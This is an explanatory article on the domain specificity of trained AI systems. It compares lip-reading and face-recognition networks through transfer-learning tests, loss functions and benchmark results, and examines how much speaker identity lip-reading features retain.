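# Domain specificity of learned AI systems: why a lip-reading model cannot recognise faces, and what that shows about generality

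## What does it mean to say that an AI system is specific to a domain?

An AI system is domain-specific when it does well on the kinds of input and question its training covered but handles others poorly or not at all. For most of the history of machine learning, trained systems were normally domain-specific. One program played chess, another transcribed telephone calls, and a third sorted photographs. Chatbots and other recent systems handle a much wider range of work, so people disagree about how narrow trained systems still are and what that narrowness implies for the progress of AI as a whole.

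Lip reading and face recognition make a convenient test case because both can be done from the same recordings. Suppose two neural networks receive the same silent clip of a person talking, and one outputs the words while the other outputs the person's name. Neither can do the other's job, because the lip reader can only spell out words and has no list of people to choose from, and the face recogniser cannot produce a sentence. Google's DeepMind and the University of Oxford built such a lip reader in 2016. ITPro's *DeepMind's AI can lip read better than humans* reports that it got 46.8% of words right on 200 randomly chosen clips, compared with 12.4% for a professional lip reader. Dartmouth's *AI Recognizes Faces but Not Like the Human Brain* (2023) reports that face networks can match or beat humans at identifying people but still miss other information that a face carries.

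### Training, tasks and domains

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers, with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network processes examples with known answers, a formula called the loss measures how wrong each output is, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces.

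Suppose the right word in a clip is "bread" and the lip-reading model gives it a probability of 0.2. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. The training algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many clips, the probability might be 0.5, which lowers the loss to 0.69. This calculation doesn't use the speaker's name. If the weights come to carry information about who is speaking, it is because that information helped predict the words or arose as a by-product.

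A task is what a model must output for a given input, such as the words spoken or the identity of a face. A domain is a kind of input together with the tasks that people do on it, such as silent video of speech or chest X-rays. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives tighter, technical definitions. It defines a domain as a pair {X, P(X)}, where X is the space of possible inputs and P(X) is the probability distribution over them. It defines a task as a pair {Y, f}, where Y is the set of possible labels and f is the function from inputs to labels that training has to find. However, *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) counts the outputs as part of the domain, and *Bayesian Transfer Learning* (2023) notes that even "transfer learning" has no standard technical definition yet.

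Under Zhuang and colleagues' definition, a lip-reading model and a face-recognition model that take the same clips share a domain and differ only in task. Their inability to do each other's task is therefore, strictly speaking, task specificity.

A system can also do worse when the task stays the same but the input changes. Language Log's *AI is brittle* quotes results for an older speech recogniser trained on only one kind of audio. Its word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words spoken) was 17.5% on telephone speech, 49.0% on an audiobook set and 69.1% on YouTube recordings. Training on 288,000 hours of audio from many sources helped, but the error rate on call-centre recordings was still 34.75%.

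Source and target can also differ in finer ways. *A Survey on Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2020) illustrates these with programs that classify reviews. The language may change from English to Arabic, the topic from hotels to restaurants, or the labels from two grades to several. Even when the two collections look alike, a review that counts as negative in one may count as neutral in the other.

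### Four tests of transfer

Transfer is the gain or loss on one task that comes from earlier training on another. Whether a trained model "carries over" to a new task depends on how much help it gets with that task. Researchers use at least four tests, and those that give the model more help are easier to pass.

The strictest test of domain specificity is zero-shot use, in which the model faces a new task with no further training. A lip-reading model's design prevents it from passing this test on naming faces. Language models can attempt many new tasks this way because a user can describe the task in the prompt and the model can answer in text. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, pointed to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, which did a passable job on many tasks that its developers had not explicitly trained it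 for. *Computer Audition* (2024) describes this as a sharp break with older practice, where moving a model to a new task meant changing its weights.

A more lenient test uses frozen features. Researchers keep the trained weights fixed, replace the output part with a small new one, and train only that part on the network's internal values. If the new part can identify people from a lip reader's internal values, the network already encoded identity and lacked only a way to output it.

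Fine-tuning also changes the old weights. The network starts with the values from its first training and then trains on the new task. When the first training is broad and serves mainly as preparation, researchers call it pretraining. For instance, researchers pretrained the language model BERT by having it predict missing words in ordinary sentences, which requires no human labelling, and then fine-tuned it for particular language tasks.

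Finally, in joint training, one network trains on both tasks at once. Zhuang and colleagues distinguish joint (or multi-task) learning, which treats the tasks as equally important, from transfer learning, which prioritises the target task. Joint training is the most lenient test because the network gets examples of every task it will have to do. Success shows that one set of weights can serve both tasks, but not that training on either task improved performance on the other.

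The same network can look specialised on one test and general on another. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) took ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and randomly split its 1,000 object classes into halves A and B. They trained an eight-layer network on A, copied its first few layers into a new network, and trained the remaining layers on B. With the copied layers frozen, copying the first two barely reduced accuracy on B, but copying the first four to seven reduced it noticeably. When the copied layers were also trained on B, the new network was more accurate than one trained on B alone, by 1.6% on average.

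As a control, Yosinski and colleagues also copied layers from a network trained on B, froze them, and retrained the rest on B. Accuracy dropped there too, mostly at layers four and five, although the task hadn't changed. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to one another during the original training, and retraining the upper layers did not restore that fit. A poor score with frozen features can therefore make the features look more specific than they are. At layers six and seven this effect faded, and specificity to the old task explained most of the accuracy lost in transfer between tasks.

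### Measuring the gain

A single number makes these comparisons exact. Let E(B) be the error on task B after training on B alone, and E(A→B) the error on B with earlier training on task A. Then

transfer gain = E(B) − E(A→B).

The gain is positive if the earlier training helped and negative if the model would have done better without it, which is called negative transfer. The term comes from psychology, and Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a Spanish speaker who learns French and keeps using Spanish words and conjugations. Similarity between two tasks can therefore hinder learning as well as help it.

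The following figures are invented, to show the arithmetic. The target task is naming faces.

| Earlier training | Labelled face clips | Error, faces alone | Error with earlier training | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lip reading | 1,000 | 20% | 15% | +5 points |
| Chest X-rays | 1,000 | 20% | 23% | −3 points |
| Lip reading | 100,000 | 4% | 5% | −1 point |

Training on lip reading first helps face recognition in the top row and hurts it in the bottom row, although both rows involve the same two tasks. With 1,000 face clips, the network can learn little from the faces alone, so what it learned from lip reading is useful. With 100,000, it can learn nearly everything from the faces themselves, and what remains of the lip reading interferes. The numbers are made up, but the pattern is a real concern. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018)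 argue that negative transfer depends on how much labelled target data there is, and that when such data is abundant, even a slightly different source can do harm. With no labelled target data, a model trained on the target alone does little better than guess, so almost any source looks useful.

Wang and colleagues define a "negative transfer gap", which is the transfer gain with its sign reversed. They require both errors to come from the same learning algorithm, so that only the earlier training differs. Suppose a newer network design, trained on the 1,000 face clips alone, reached an error of 12%. Comparing that with the 15% in the top row would make the lip-reading training look harmful, even though the difference came from the design.

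### Three meanings of "general"

"General" can describe a trained system, a way of building systems, or a trend, and the debate about narrowness often slides between them.

A general model is one trained system that does many tasks with the same weights. A general method works in many domains, even if each use of it produces a separate specialist. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is an example of a general method because the same algorithm reached superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi, though DeepMind trained it separately for each game. General progress means that abilities improve in many domains over the same period. It could come from a single general model or from many specialists.

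Bommasani and colleagues describe the history of machine learning as one of increasing reuse. From the 1990s, one learning algorithm could serve many applications, though experts still had to write domain-specific code to prepare images or sentences for it. Deep learning removed much of that code from about 2010, and the same network architecture could then serve many applications. Developers later began to reuse the trained model itself. Bommasani and colleagues call such models foundation models, which are trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

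The method used to build a network can apply to more domains than what the network has learned. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 image networks on 12 datasets and concluded that the architectures generalised well across datasets, but the features learned from ImageNet were less general than people had supposed. Pretraining on ImageNet helped minimally on two small datasets that required distinguishing between similar classes.

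Official definitions of general-purpose AI tend to use the lenient tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers systems that "can perform or can be adapted to perform a wide range of tasks", and excludes self-driving cars as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* even includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to related problems. A system can therefore count as general-purpose even if it fails most zero-shot tests outside its field.

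Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, told Fortune (2020) that he did not believe in "artificial general intelligence" and that it was wrong to think of human intelligence as a single, general-purpose system. He preferred goals such as software that transfers skills from one task to another or learns from less data, both of which can be measured.

### The argument from narrowness

Some people draw a conclusion about AI progress as a whole from cases like the lip reader. The observation underneath is older than this example: Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Lukas Gloor's remark that chess programs beat the best human players but "would fail terribly at operating a car", although Gloor himself went on to argue that algorithms were becoming more versatile. Spelled out, the argument runs:

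1. Trained models do not carry over. A network that has mastered one task cannot do another.
2. Each new domain therefore needs its own data and its own engineering.
3. So success in several domains is a row of separate achievements, and not progress towards a general system.

Premise 1 is about general models, premise 2 is mostly about how much a general method reduces the work, and the conclusion is about general progress. Each "therefore" needs its own support, because even if a model fails to carry over to a new domain, the next model could still take little work to build.

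Several kinds of evidence bear on premise 1. Researchers have looked for information about the speaker inside lip-reading networks, measured transfer gains between many pairs of tasks, and compared networks trained on both tasks with networks trained on only one. For language models, the relevant experiments train on one kind of problem, such as mathematics, and test on others. How this evidence affects the premise depends on which test of transfer is meant. The premise is far easier to defend as a claim about zero-shot use than as a claim about fine-tuning.

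Premise 2 is about the resources needed to take existing methods or models into a new field, so the evidence is how many labelled examples and how much expert time, computing power and new code developers used when they did this. The most direct evidence about the conclusion is the scores of many models on many different tests, which show whether abilities rise together or one at a time. Even if abilities rose together strongly, the cause would be uncertain, because developers who worked hard on every domain at once could produce the same pattern without any transfer between domains.

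## Why can a lip-reading network not recognise faces?

A lip reader and a face recogniser can start from the same recording, but their designers crop it differently and train the networks with different loss functions. Each system therefore discards information that the other task needs.

### From silent video to text

Assael, Shillingford and colleagues (2016), in *LipNet*, described what they believed was the first neural network with all its layers trained together to read whole sentences from video of the lips. They worked at Oxford and DeepMind, but LipNet is not the system that got 46.8% of words right. They trained it on the GRID corpus, in which 34 people read out six-word commands such as "set blue by A four please". Each position has between 4 and 25 possible words, so the grammar allows only 64,000 sentences.

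Before the network receives any input, ordinary image software finds the face in each frame of the video and marks 68 landmarks on it, such as the corners of the mouth. The software uses these landmarks to straighten the image and cut out a colour rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels around the mouth. A three-second clip at 25 frames a second becomes 75 small pictures of a mouth.

LipNet's first three layers are convolutional. They slide small filters across each picture and add up the pixels under each filter, weighted by numbers learned in training. The filters span three neighbouring frames, so they can respond to movement, such as lips parting. Two recurrent layers then pass information forwards and backwards along the clip, so the output for each frame can depend on the whole sentence. This context matters because "p", "b" and "m" look almost identical from the front. The last layer gives each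 frame a probability for each of 27 characters and a "blank".

LipNet has to turn those 75 frames into a sentence of about 25 characters, but the training text doesn't mark which frame belongs to which letter. Its loss, connectionist temporal classification, therefore adds up the probabilities of all the frame-by-frame sequences that give the right sentence once repeated characters are merged and blanks are deleted. For a three-frame clip of the word "am", there are five such sequences: a-a-m, a-m-m, blank-a-m, a-blank-m and a-m-blank. If each had a probability of 0.1, the probability of "am" would be 0.5 and the loss, its negative logarithm, would be 0.69.

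LipNet's word error rate (WER) was 11.4% on four speakers excluded from its training data. Three hearing-impaired lip-readers averaged 47.7% on GRID sentences.

Current lip readers have the same stages with stronger parts. Their standard input is a crop of 96 by 96 pixels at 25 frames a second (Jain and Harte, 2026, *The Lipreading Gap*). One system, FLARE, shifts each frame to a standard face position, crops the lips and converts the image to greyscale (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Visual Speech Representations via Cross-Modal Distillation and Joint Face-Lip Modeling*). Convolutional layers turn each frame into a list of several hundred numbers. A sequence model called a Conformer then relates each frame to its neighbours and to the rest of the clip, and a decoder writes the text. In the strongest version, the decoder is a language model with 7 billion weights.

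Zhang and colleagues first trained FLARE to predict a coded form of the internal values that Whisper, a speech recogniser, produces from the soundtrack. They then trained it on transcripts. FLARE's word error rate is 13.2% on LRS3, a benchmark of clips from TED and TEDx talks. These talks have no fixed grammar, which makes them much harder to lip-read than GRID.

### From a photograph to an identity

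Face recognition usually starts from still images. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) used five facial points to align each face and crop it to 112 by 112 pixels. A convolutional network then turned the cropped image into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents the face.

During training, the network also has a final layer with one list of 512 numbers for each person in the training set. This list acts as that person's "centre". The network scales all embeddings and centres to a fixed length, so only their directions matter. For one photograph, the ArcFace loss is

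L = −ln( T / (T + R) ),

where T = exp(s · cos(θ + m)), and R is the sum of exp(s · cos θⱼ) over every other person j.

- θ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the centre of the person it shows.
- θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and the centre of some other person j.
- s is a scale, which Deng and colleagues set to 64. Cosines only range from −1 to 1, and multiplying them by 64 allows the exponentials to differ sharply.
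- m is the margin, which they set to 0.5 radians, or about 28.6 degrees. Adding it makes the photograph count as further from its own centre than it is.

Suppose the training set contains two people, and an embedding lies 40 degrees from the right centre and 70 degrees from the wrong one. Without the margin, the loss would be practically zero, and training would leave the embedding where it was. With the margin, the 40 degrees count as 68.6, only slightly less than 70. The loss is then about 0.22, so training keeps moving the embedding towards the right centre. At 30 degrees, with the other angle unchanged, the loss falls to about 0.00001.

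After training, Deng and colleagues removed the layer of centres and kept only the embeddings. To compare two photographs, the system calculates the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, called the cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system counts a similarity above a chosen threshold as a match. To name a face, it compares the face with stored photographs of known people, who need not have appeared in training. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of photograph pairs, ArcFace judged 99.83% of pairs correctly after Deng and colleagues had removed people who appeared in both the training and test sets.

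For video, the face recognition system averaged the embeddings of all the frames. An average doesn't depend on order, so a clip played backwards would produce the same result. That is harmless for identifying someone, but it discards the order of mouth movements, which is needed to lip-read a sentence.

### No output for identity

The simplest reason is that a lip-reading network can only output text. LipNet's last layer produces characters, and FLARE's decoder is also limited to text, though its vocabulary is much larger.

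This limitation may be easy to fix. ArcFace also has no list of names when in use. It compares faces by the cosine similarity of its internal values, and engineers could compare a lip reader's internal values in the same way. Whether that would work depends on how much information about the speaker those values contain.

### The crop

Preprocessing removes some of that information before the input reaches the network. A mouth crop leaves out the eyes, eyebrows and hairline, and a grey crop also loses skin and lip colour. Alignment removes differences in the size and tilt of the head. What remains still has some use for identification, though a face recogniser has much more to work with. Assael and colleagues list biometric identification among the possible uses of machine lip reading.

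The crop is a design choice, however, and lip readers can do better without it. FLARE can take the whole face alongside the lips. In one LRS3 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the same trained model had a WER of 32.9% with the lips alone, 29.4% with the face alone and 25.4% with both. The rest of the face evidently helps the model read words, particularly when the head is turned. A lip reader that receives the full face still can't name anyone, so the crop can't be the whole explanation.

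The opposite transfer, from faces to words, has had some success. Assael and colleagues describe a 2016 Stanford project that froze a network trained on faces and trained a recurrent network on its internal values to classify ten spoken words. The best version got 56.0% right, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common words. The frozen network had clearly kept some information about mouth shape. But 56% is still a poor score, and the researchers did not train the two networks jointly, which might have improved it.

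### Opposite invariances

A network is invariant to some aspect of its input if changing that aspect leaves the output the same. A good lip reader is invariant to who is speaking, and a good face recogniser is invariant to what the person is saying.

Suppose Ana and Ben each say "blue" and "white", which gives four clips and six pairs. The table shows how each loss affects the outputs for each pair.

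| Pair of clips | Lip-reading loss | Face-recognition loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ana "blue", Ben "blue" | pulls together | pushes apart |
| Ana "white", Ben "white" | pulls together | pushes apart |
| Ana "blue", Ana "white" | pushes apart | pulls together |
| Ben "blue", Ben "white" | pushes apart | pulls together |
| Ana "blue", Ben "white" | pushes apart | pushes apart |
| Ana "white", Ben "blue" | pushes apart | pushes apart |

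The two losses conflict on four of the six pairs. No single output can satisfy both, because Ana's "blue" and Ben's "blue" would have to be both the same and different.

The lip-reading loss compares each clip with its transcript, so the network must produce the same text for two clips with the same transcript. ArcFace compares each photograph with its person's centre, so the embeddings of two photographs of Ana must be close to the same centre. The pulling and pushing follow from these comparisons, although neither loss compares inputs in pairs.

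The two tasks conflict only at the output. An earlier layer could describe each clip with two numbers, one for the word (+1 for "blue", −1 for "white") and one for the speaker (+1 for Ana, −1 for Ben). A lip reader's last layer could then use the first number and give the second a weight of zero, while a face recogniser's last layer could do the reverse. Both tasks could share all the layers before the last.

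ArcFace penalises unwanted information more strongly than a lip-reading loss does. It acts on the direction of the embedding itself, so the loss rises if the shape of Ana's mouth turns her embedding away from her centre. A lip-reading loss does not rise when a value inside the network varies with the speaker, as long as the last layer ignores that value, so a lip reader can retain information about identity.

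In practice, neither kind of network becomes fully invariant. Deng and colleagues trained an ArcFace network on a smaller set of about 10,000 people and found that its embeddings of each person's training photographs lay on average 38 degrees from their mean. LipNet's word error rate was 11.4% on new speakers and 4.8% on new recordings of speakers who had appeared in training. A lip reader that was fully invariant to the speaker would do equally well on both.

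### Narrowness within lip reading

Tests with unfamiliar speech reveal more than the failure to name faces, because in those tests the system has the right kind of input and output and can still fail.

In *The Lipreading Gap*, Jain and Harte tested four publicly available lip-reading models on 2,189 isolated English words. The clips came from an earlier study in which 410 native English speakers watched silent videos and guessed the words. The participants' word error rate (WER) was 83%. The best model, the larger version of Auto-AVSR, reached 65%, but the other three did worse than people, at 96%, 111% and 198%. WER can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. The model with the highest WER used a language model as its decoder and often produced a phrase for a single word, such as "you are not alone" for "gondola".

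The larger Auto-AVSR has a word error rate of only about 20% on LRS3. It was trained on continuous speech, where the surrounding words help clarify ambiguous lip movements, but isolated words lack that context.

Jain and Harte then asked which words the models got wrong. They ranked the words by how often each occurred in LRS3's training text and by how hard people had found them to lip-read. Across the four models, errors had a mean correlation of 0.35 with training frequency and 0.22 with visual difficulty, ignoring the signs. Jain and Harte conclude that the models rely mainly on memorised language patterns.

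The correlations support a weaker conclusion, because squaring them shows that frequency accounts for only roughly 12% of the variation in the error rankings and visual difficulty for about 5%. "Visual difficulty" here also means difficulty for people. The best model correctly identified 75% of the sounds in the group "k", "g" and "ng", compared with 33% for people. Jain and Harte acknowledge that models might pick up subtle movements that people miss, which would weaken the link with human difficulty even if the models had memorised nothing. They prefer the language explanation because of the frequency result, which is reasonable, but frequent words may also be easier for other reasons, such as their length.

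Their other main argument comes from a program that used no video. It received the first few phonemes (speech sounds) of the correct word and used statistics from LRS3's training text to pick the most likely word beginning with them. It got 41% of the words right when given three phonemes. People got 17% right, and the best model got 35%.

This comparison favours the text-only program, because no lip reader receives the true phonemes. In the classification that Jain and Harte use, "p", "b" and "m" share one mouth shape, the vowels of "bit" and "bee" share another with the "y" of "yes", and "d", "t", "n" and the "th" of "think" share a third. A lip reader that correctly identified all three mouth shapes in "bit" would still have 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations of sounds to choose from, including "pin" and "mean". The text-only program receives the exact three sounds, which in a word this short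 make up the whole word.

With only two true phonemes, the program's accuracy dropped to between 11% and 13%, below the human score. The scoring is also uneven, because the 35% is 100 minus the word error rate, which would treat "crosswalk and" as a complete failure on "crosswalk". The experiment does establish that the beginning of an English word narrows down the rest considerably, but it can't show how much of the model's success comes from such patterns. A fairer program would receive only the mouth shapes.

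### New test sets

Testing existing systems on new recordings gives better evidence of narrowness. LRS3's test set contains less than an hour of video, and researchers have used it for years to compare designs. In *Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?*, Djilali, Narayan and colleagues (2023) closely followed the procedure used to build LRS3 to create a new test set, WildVSR. A broad range of public models had significantly higher error rates on WildVSR, which the researchers attributed to slightly harder clips.

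*AVSRBench* (Jain and Harte, 2026) used test material further from the training data, including GRID, the corpus LipNet had used. The table gives word error rates (WERs) for lip reading without sound. The LRS3 and GRID figures for the first three systems come from *AVSRBench*, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues, whose LRS3 figures for AV-HuBERT and Llama-AVSR are about two points lower.

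| System | LRS3 | WildVSR | GRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-AVSR | 19.1% | 38.6% | 66.5% |
| AV-HuBERT | 28.7% | 48.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama-AVSR | 26.2% | 49.1% | 116.4% |
| FLARE, with language model | 13.2% | 34.3% | not tested |

FLARE's WildVSR score slightly understates its performance, because FLARE normally uses the face as well and that test set supplies only lip crops. But the other models show the same pattern, and they use only lip crops anyway.

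LipNet's 2016 error rate on GRID, 11.4%, is far lower than that of any of the newer systems. LipNet had been trained on GRID's six-word grammar, and the newer systems had not. The results come from different selections of GRID clips, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. AV-HuBERT transcribed "place blue in b 7 please" as "but it's blue and pizzaval bees". Some of the newer systems' errors on GRID come from the scoring. Even when AV-HuBERT worked from sound alone, it got 42.4% of GRID's words wrong, mostly through spellings such as "be 7" for "b 7".

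*AVSRBench* also measures how camera angle and speaker affect the error rate. Turning the camera by 30 degrees raised it by less than three points. In a different set of recordings, moving from a frontal view to a full profile raised Auto-AVSR's WER from 64.9% to 92.5%. Auto-AVSR's WER was 26.2% on three professional lipspeakers, who are trained to articulate clearly for deaf audiences, and 43.2% on comparable volunteers. Three professionals are a small sample, but the result fits LipNet's weaker results on new speakers.

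New test sets may simply be harder. Lin, Petridis and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers*, tried to rule this out by selecting YouTube clips that matched LRS3's test set in length, background noise, speech rate and head position, and in the speakers' age, gender and skin tone. The five systems they tested, using both sound and video, all had a WER of 1.5% or less on LRS3 and between 14.0% and 23.5% on the matched clips. Errors in the new transcripts can't explain much of this gap, because a manual check of one hour found a WER of only 2.3%.

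These systems also received the audio, so the result isn't a direct measure of lip reading. The matching also didn't cover accent or vocabulary, and the systems did worse on words that aren't in LRS3's test set. When Lin and colleagues allowed longer clips, four of the five systems improved, and one system's word error rate fell from 18.6% to 9.9%. Longer clips provide more context, which again suggests that these systems depend heavily on neighbouring words.

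Even so, the changes that improved results on LRS3 also helped on WildVSR, though the systems remain much worse on its unfamiliar recordings. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, giving Auto-AVSR more training data lowered its WER from 23.5% to 19.1% on LRS3 and from 49.3% to 38.6% on WildVSR. The strongest version of FLARE had a WER 10.2 points lower than the weakest on LRS3 and 13.6 points lower on WildVSR.

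## What does a lip-reading network learn about who is speaking?

Lip-reading training does not penalise information about the speaker, so some may remain in the network. The frozen-features test can show whether it does.

Researchers usually test this with speaker verification, in which a system receives two clips and decides whether they show the same person. As with ArcFace, the decision depends on a similarity threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system accept fewer different-person pairs but reject more same-person pairs. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the system makes both mistakes at the same rate. An EER of 1% means about ten mistakes per 1,000 pairs of each kind, while random guessing gives an EER of 50%.

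### How AV-HuBERT learns

Most of the evidence comes from AV-HuBERT, one of the lip readers that did badly on GRID's six-word commands. Shi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Audio-Visual Speech Representation by Masked Multimodal Cluster Prediction*, designed it to learn from talking videos without transcripts. It takes the usual grey mouth crops together with the soundtrack, and its pretraining repeats a cycle of four steps:

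1. A clustering program describes the sound at each video frame with 39 numbers and sorts the frames into 100 groups with similar numbers. Each frame's group number becomes its label, so no person has to label anything.
2. The training program hides stretches of the input. In the last round, it replaces pieces of the mouth video with pieces from elsewhere in the same clip. It also removes the sound completely from about a quarter of the examples and the video from another quarter, which prevents the network from relying on sound alone.
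3. The network predicts the group number of each hidden frame from whatever remains. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right group.
4. The clustering program sorts the frames again, this time by the network's own internal values, and training continues with the new labels. Shi and colleagues ran five rounds and increased the number of groups to 2,000.

Over the rounds, the groups came to resemble speech sounds. If someone labelled each group with its most common speech sound, the labels would be right for 30% of frames in the first round and 69% in the fifth.

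Shi and colleagues turned the pretrained network into a lip reader by removing the sound, adding a decoder and fine-tuning the network on transcribed video. With 30 hours of transcripts, the large version had a word error rate (WER) of 32.5% on LRS3, compared with 92.3% for the same network without pretraining. With 433 hours, the figures were 28.6% and 62.3%.

No label in this process identifies a speaker. However, the first labels come from the sound, and voices differ, so information about the speaker may have helped the network predict those labels.

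### Identity in the frozen features

Zhang, Wan and Pan (2022), in *Is Lip Region-of-Interest Sufficient for Lipreading?*, trained one version of AV-HuBERT on mouth crops and another on whole faces. AV-HuBERT has 12 transformer blocks, groups of layers that relate the frames of a clip to one another. The researchers froze AV-HuBERT and trained a small three-layer network on the fourth block's output to name the speakers in the training set. They then removed the layer that output the names, much as Deng and colleagues did with ArcFace, and compared new clips by cosine similarity.

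The table gives their results on LRS3. The hours refer to labelled video, with speaker labels for verification and transcripts for lip reading.

| Input | Verification EER, 30 hours | Verification EER, 433 hours | Lip-reading WER, 30 hours | Lip-reading WER, 433 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth crop | 2.03% | 1.03% | 47.7% | 40.3% |
| Whole face | 1.70% | 0.76% | 39.9% | 33.8% |

The frozen values separated speakers almost perfectly on this test, even when the images showed only the mouth. Using whole faces improved both this separation and lip reading. Both kinds of image were 96 by 96 pixels, so the mouth was less than half as wide in the whole-face images.

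Without pretraining, showing a network the whole face instead of just the mouth hardly helped. A network trained from scratch on 433 hours of video had a word error rate of 57.1% with faces and 57.8% with mouths, and with 30 hours, using whole faces raised the error rate. The rest of the face gives a network more irrelevant detail to memorise, and pretraining on a lot of video seems to reduce that problem.

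Zhang, Wan and Pan's experiments give little support to their suggestion that faces may have improved lip reading partly by providing better information about the speaker. Covering the top 30% of the face, including the eyes, raised the word error rate only from 42.5% to 42.7%, although the eyes are useful for identifying people. Covering the neck area as well raised it to 44.1%, and covering the sides too raised it to 47.6%, about the same as with the mouth crop. Later experiments with FLARE suggest that head position matters more. Zhang and colleagues found that FLARE's errors increased as the head turned when its input showed only the lips, but found no significant relationship when its input showed the face.

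### Same speaker or same recording?

The EER of 1.03% may be partly due to the recordings. Afouras, Chung and Zisserman (2018), in *LRS3-TED*, explain that they did not label identities in LRS3, but separated the training and test sets by video and relied on the fact that people rarely give more than one TED talk. Each "speaker" in LRS3 is therefore probably a single talk.

Zhang, Wan and Pan do not say how they formed their test pairs. But if few speakers appear in more than one talk, the two clips in nearly every same-speaker pair must come from the same recording. They would then share the lighting, camera, speaker's make-up or stubble, and perhaps a headset microphone near the mouth. The whole-face images also include part of the neck, where a collar might show. A classifier could use any of these to match the clips, and it would have learned to do so in training, because the training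 labels also fail to separate the speaker from the recording.

Zhang, Wan and Pan also don't report how well the same classifier would do with raw pixels or an untrained network. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from AV-HuBERT's pretraining.

*AV-SUPERB* (Tseng, Berry and colleagues, 2023) provides a better test. It uses VoxCeleb2, which other researchers had made for speaker recognition from YouTube clips of about 6,000 people. The clips include interviews and talks, indoors and outdoors. Tseng and colleagues froze AV-HuBERT, set its sound input to zero, and trained a two-layer network to identify speakers from a weighted average of the values in AV-HuBERT's transformer blocks. They then compared clips from the test set by cosine similarity.

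AV-HuBERT's silent video features gave an EER of 11.9%, compared with 36.3% for a simple description of the edges in each image, which involves no pretraining. The features therefore contain a lot of information about the speaker, although their error rate is more than ten times that on LRS3. Shared recordings may explain only part of that gap, because the classifiers and training data also differ.

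The VoxCeleb2 result may also have a flaw. Shi, Mohamed and Hsu (2022) point out in *Learning Lip-Based Audio-Visual Speaker Embeddings with AV-HuBERT* that the original pretraining included clips from VoxCeleb2's test set. The network received no names with the clips, but it may have learned those faces unusually well.

### After training on transcripts

In pretraining, AV-HuBERT predicts group numbers and usually has the sound, so it is not lip reading in the ordinary sense. Fine-tuning on transcripts might have erased the information about identity. Tseng and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment with a version of AV-HuBERT fine-tuned for lip reading on 433 hours of LRS3. They froze the new weights and trained a new classifier.

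The EER on silent video was 11.4%, half a point lower than before, and the character error rate for reading silent speech from the frozen features fell from 50.9% to 35.5%. The network had become much better at encoding words and had lost no measurable information about speakers. The drop in EER is too small to show that lip reading helps identification, but the EER would have risen if training had erased information about identity.

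This is the most direct evidence on the lip-reading example, although the network started from AV-HuBERT's pretraining. A network trained only on transcripts from the start, as LipNet was, might keep less information about who is speaking. FLARE reads lips far better than AV-HuBERT, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it for speaker identity, so it is unclear whether better lip readers keep more of this information or less.

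The same experiments also show the limits of AV-HuBERT's features. MAViL, a network pretrained on a broad range of video, did worse than AV-HuBERT on speakers, with an EER of 24.6%. But MAViL's features gave an accuracy of 79.4% at recognising actions in a standard set of silent clips, compared with 37.6% for AV-HuBERT's. Pretraining on speech seems to have produced features suited to talking faces, but they carried over much less well to other video.

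### How far this is from face recognition

Checking whether two clips show the same person is much easier than finding one person among many. Suppose a system with an equal error rate (EER) of 1% compares a face with stored pictures of 100,000 other people. At the threshold that gives this rate, it would wrongly accept about 1,000 of them. With an EER of 11.9%, it would accept about 11,900. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches, but the system would miss the right person more often.

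The test sets differ too much for an exact comparison with ArcFace, but none of the lip-reading results suggests similar accuracy. Shi, Mohamed and Hsu report one comparison that seems more favourable to lip-reading. On VoxCeleb2, RetinaFace, which they describe as a widely used face recognition model, had an EER of 14.6% from a still image. However, the paper they cite for RetinaFace is about locating faces in pictures, so this is a weak standard.

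### Fine-tuning for identity

Shi, Mohamed and Hsu mainly studied the effect of letting identity training change all of AV-HuBERT's weights. They repeated the pretraining on about 2,800 hours of video, this time without VoxCeleb2's test clips. They then fine-tuned the network to name speakers from sound and mouth video together, and tested how well it verified speakers on new clips. For comparison, they trained the same network from scratch.

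The last column of the table gives the result for a pretrained network that received only sound during fine-tuning and testing.

| Labelled data | EER from scratch | EER with pretraining | Transfer gain | EER with pretraining, sound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 32.8% | 16.7% | 16.1 points | 20.1% |
| 50 hours | 21.5% | 7.4% | 14.1 points | 10.7% |
| 500 hours | 6.5% | 3.7% | 2.8 points | 4.9% |
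| All 2,442 hours | 5.1% | 2.4% | 2.7 points | 3.4% |

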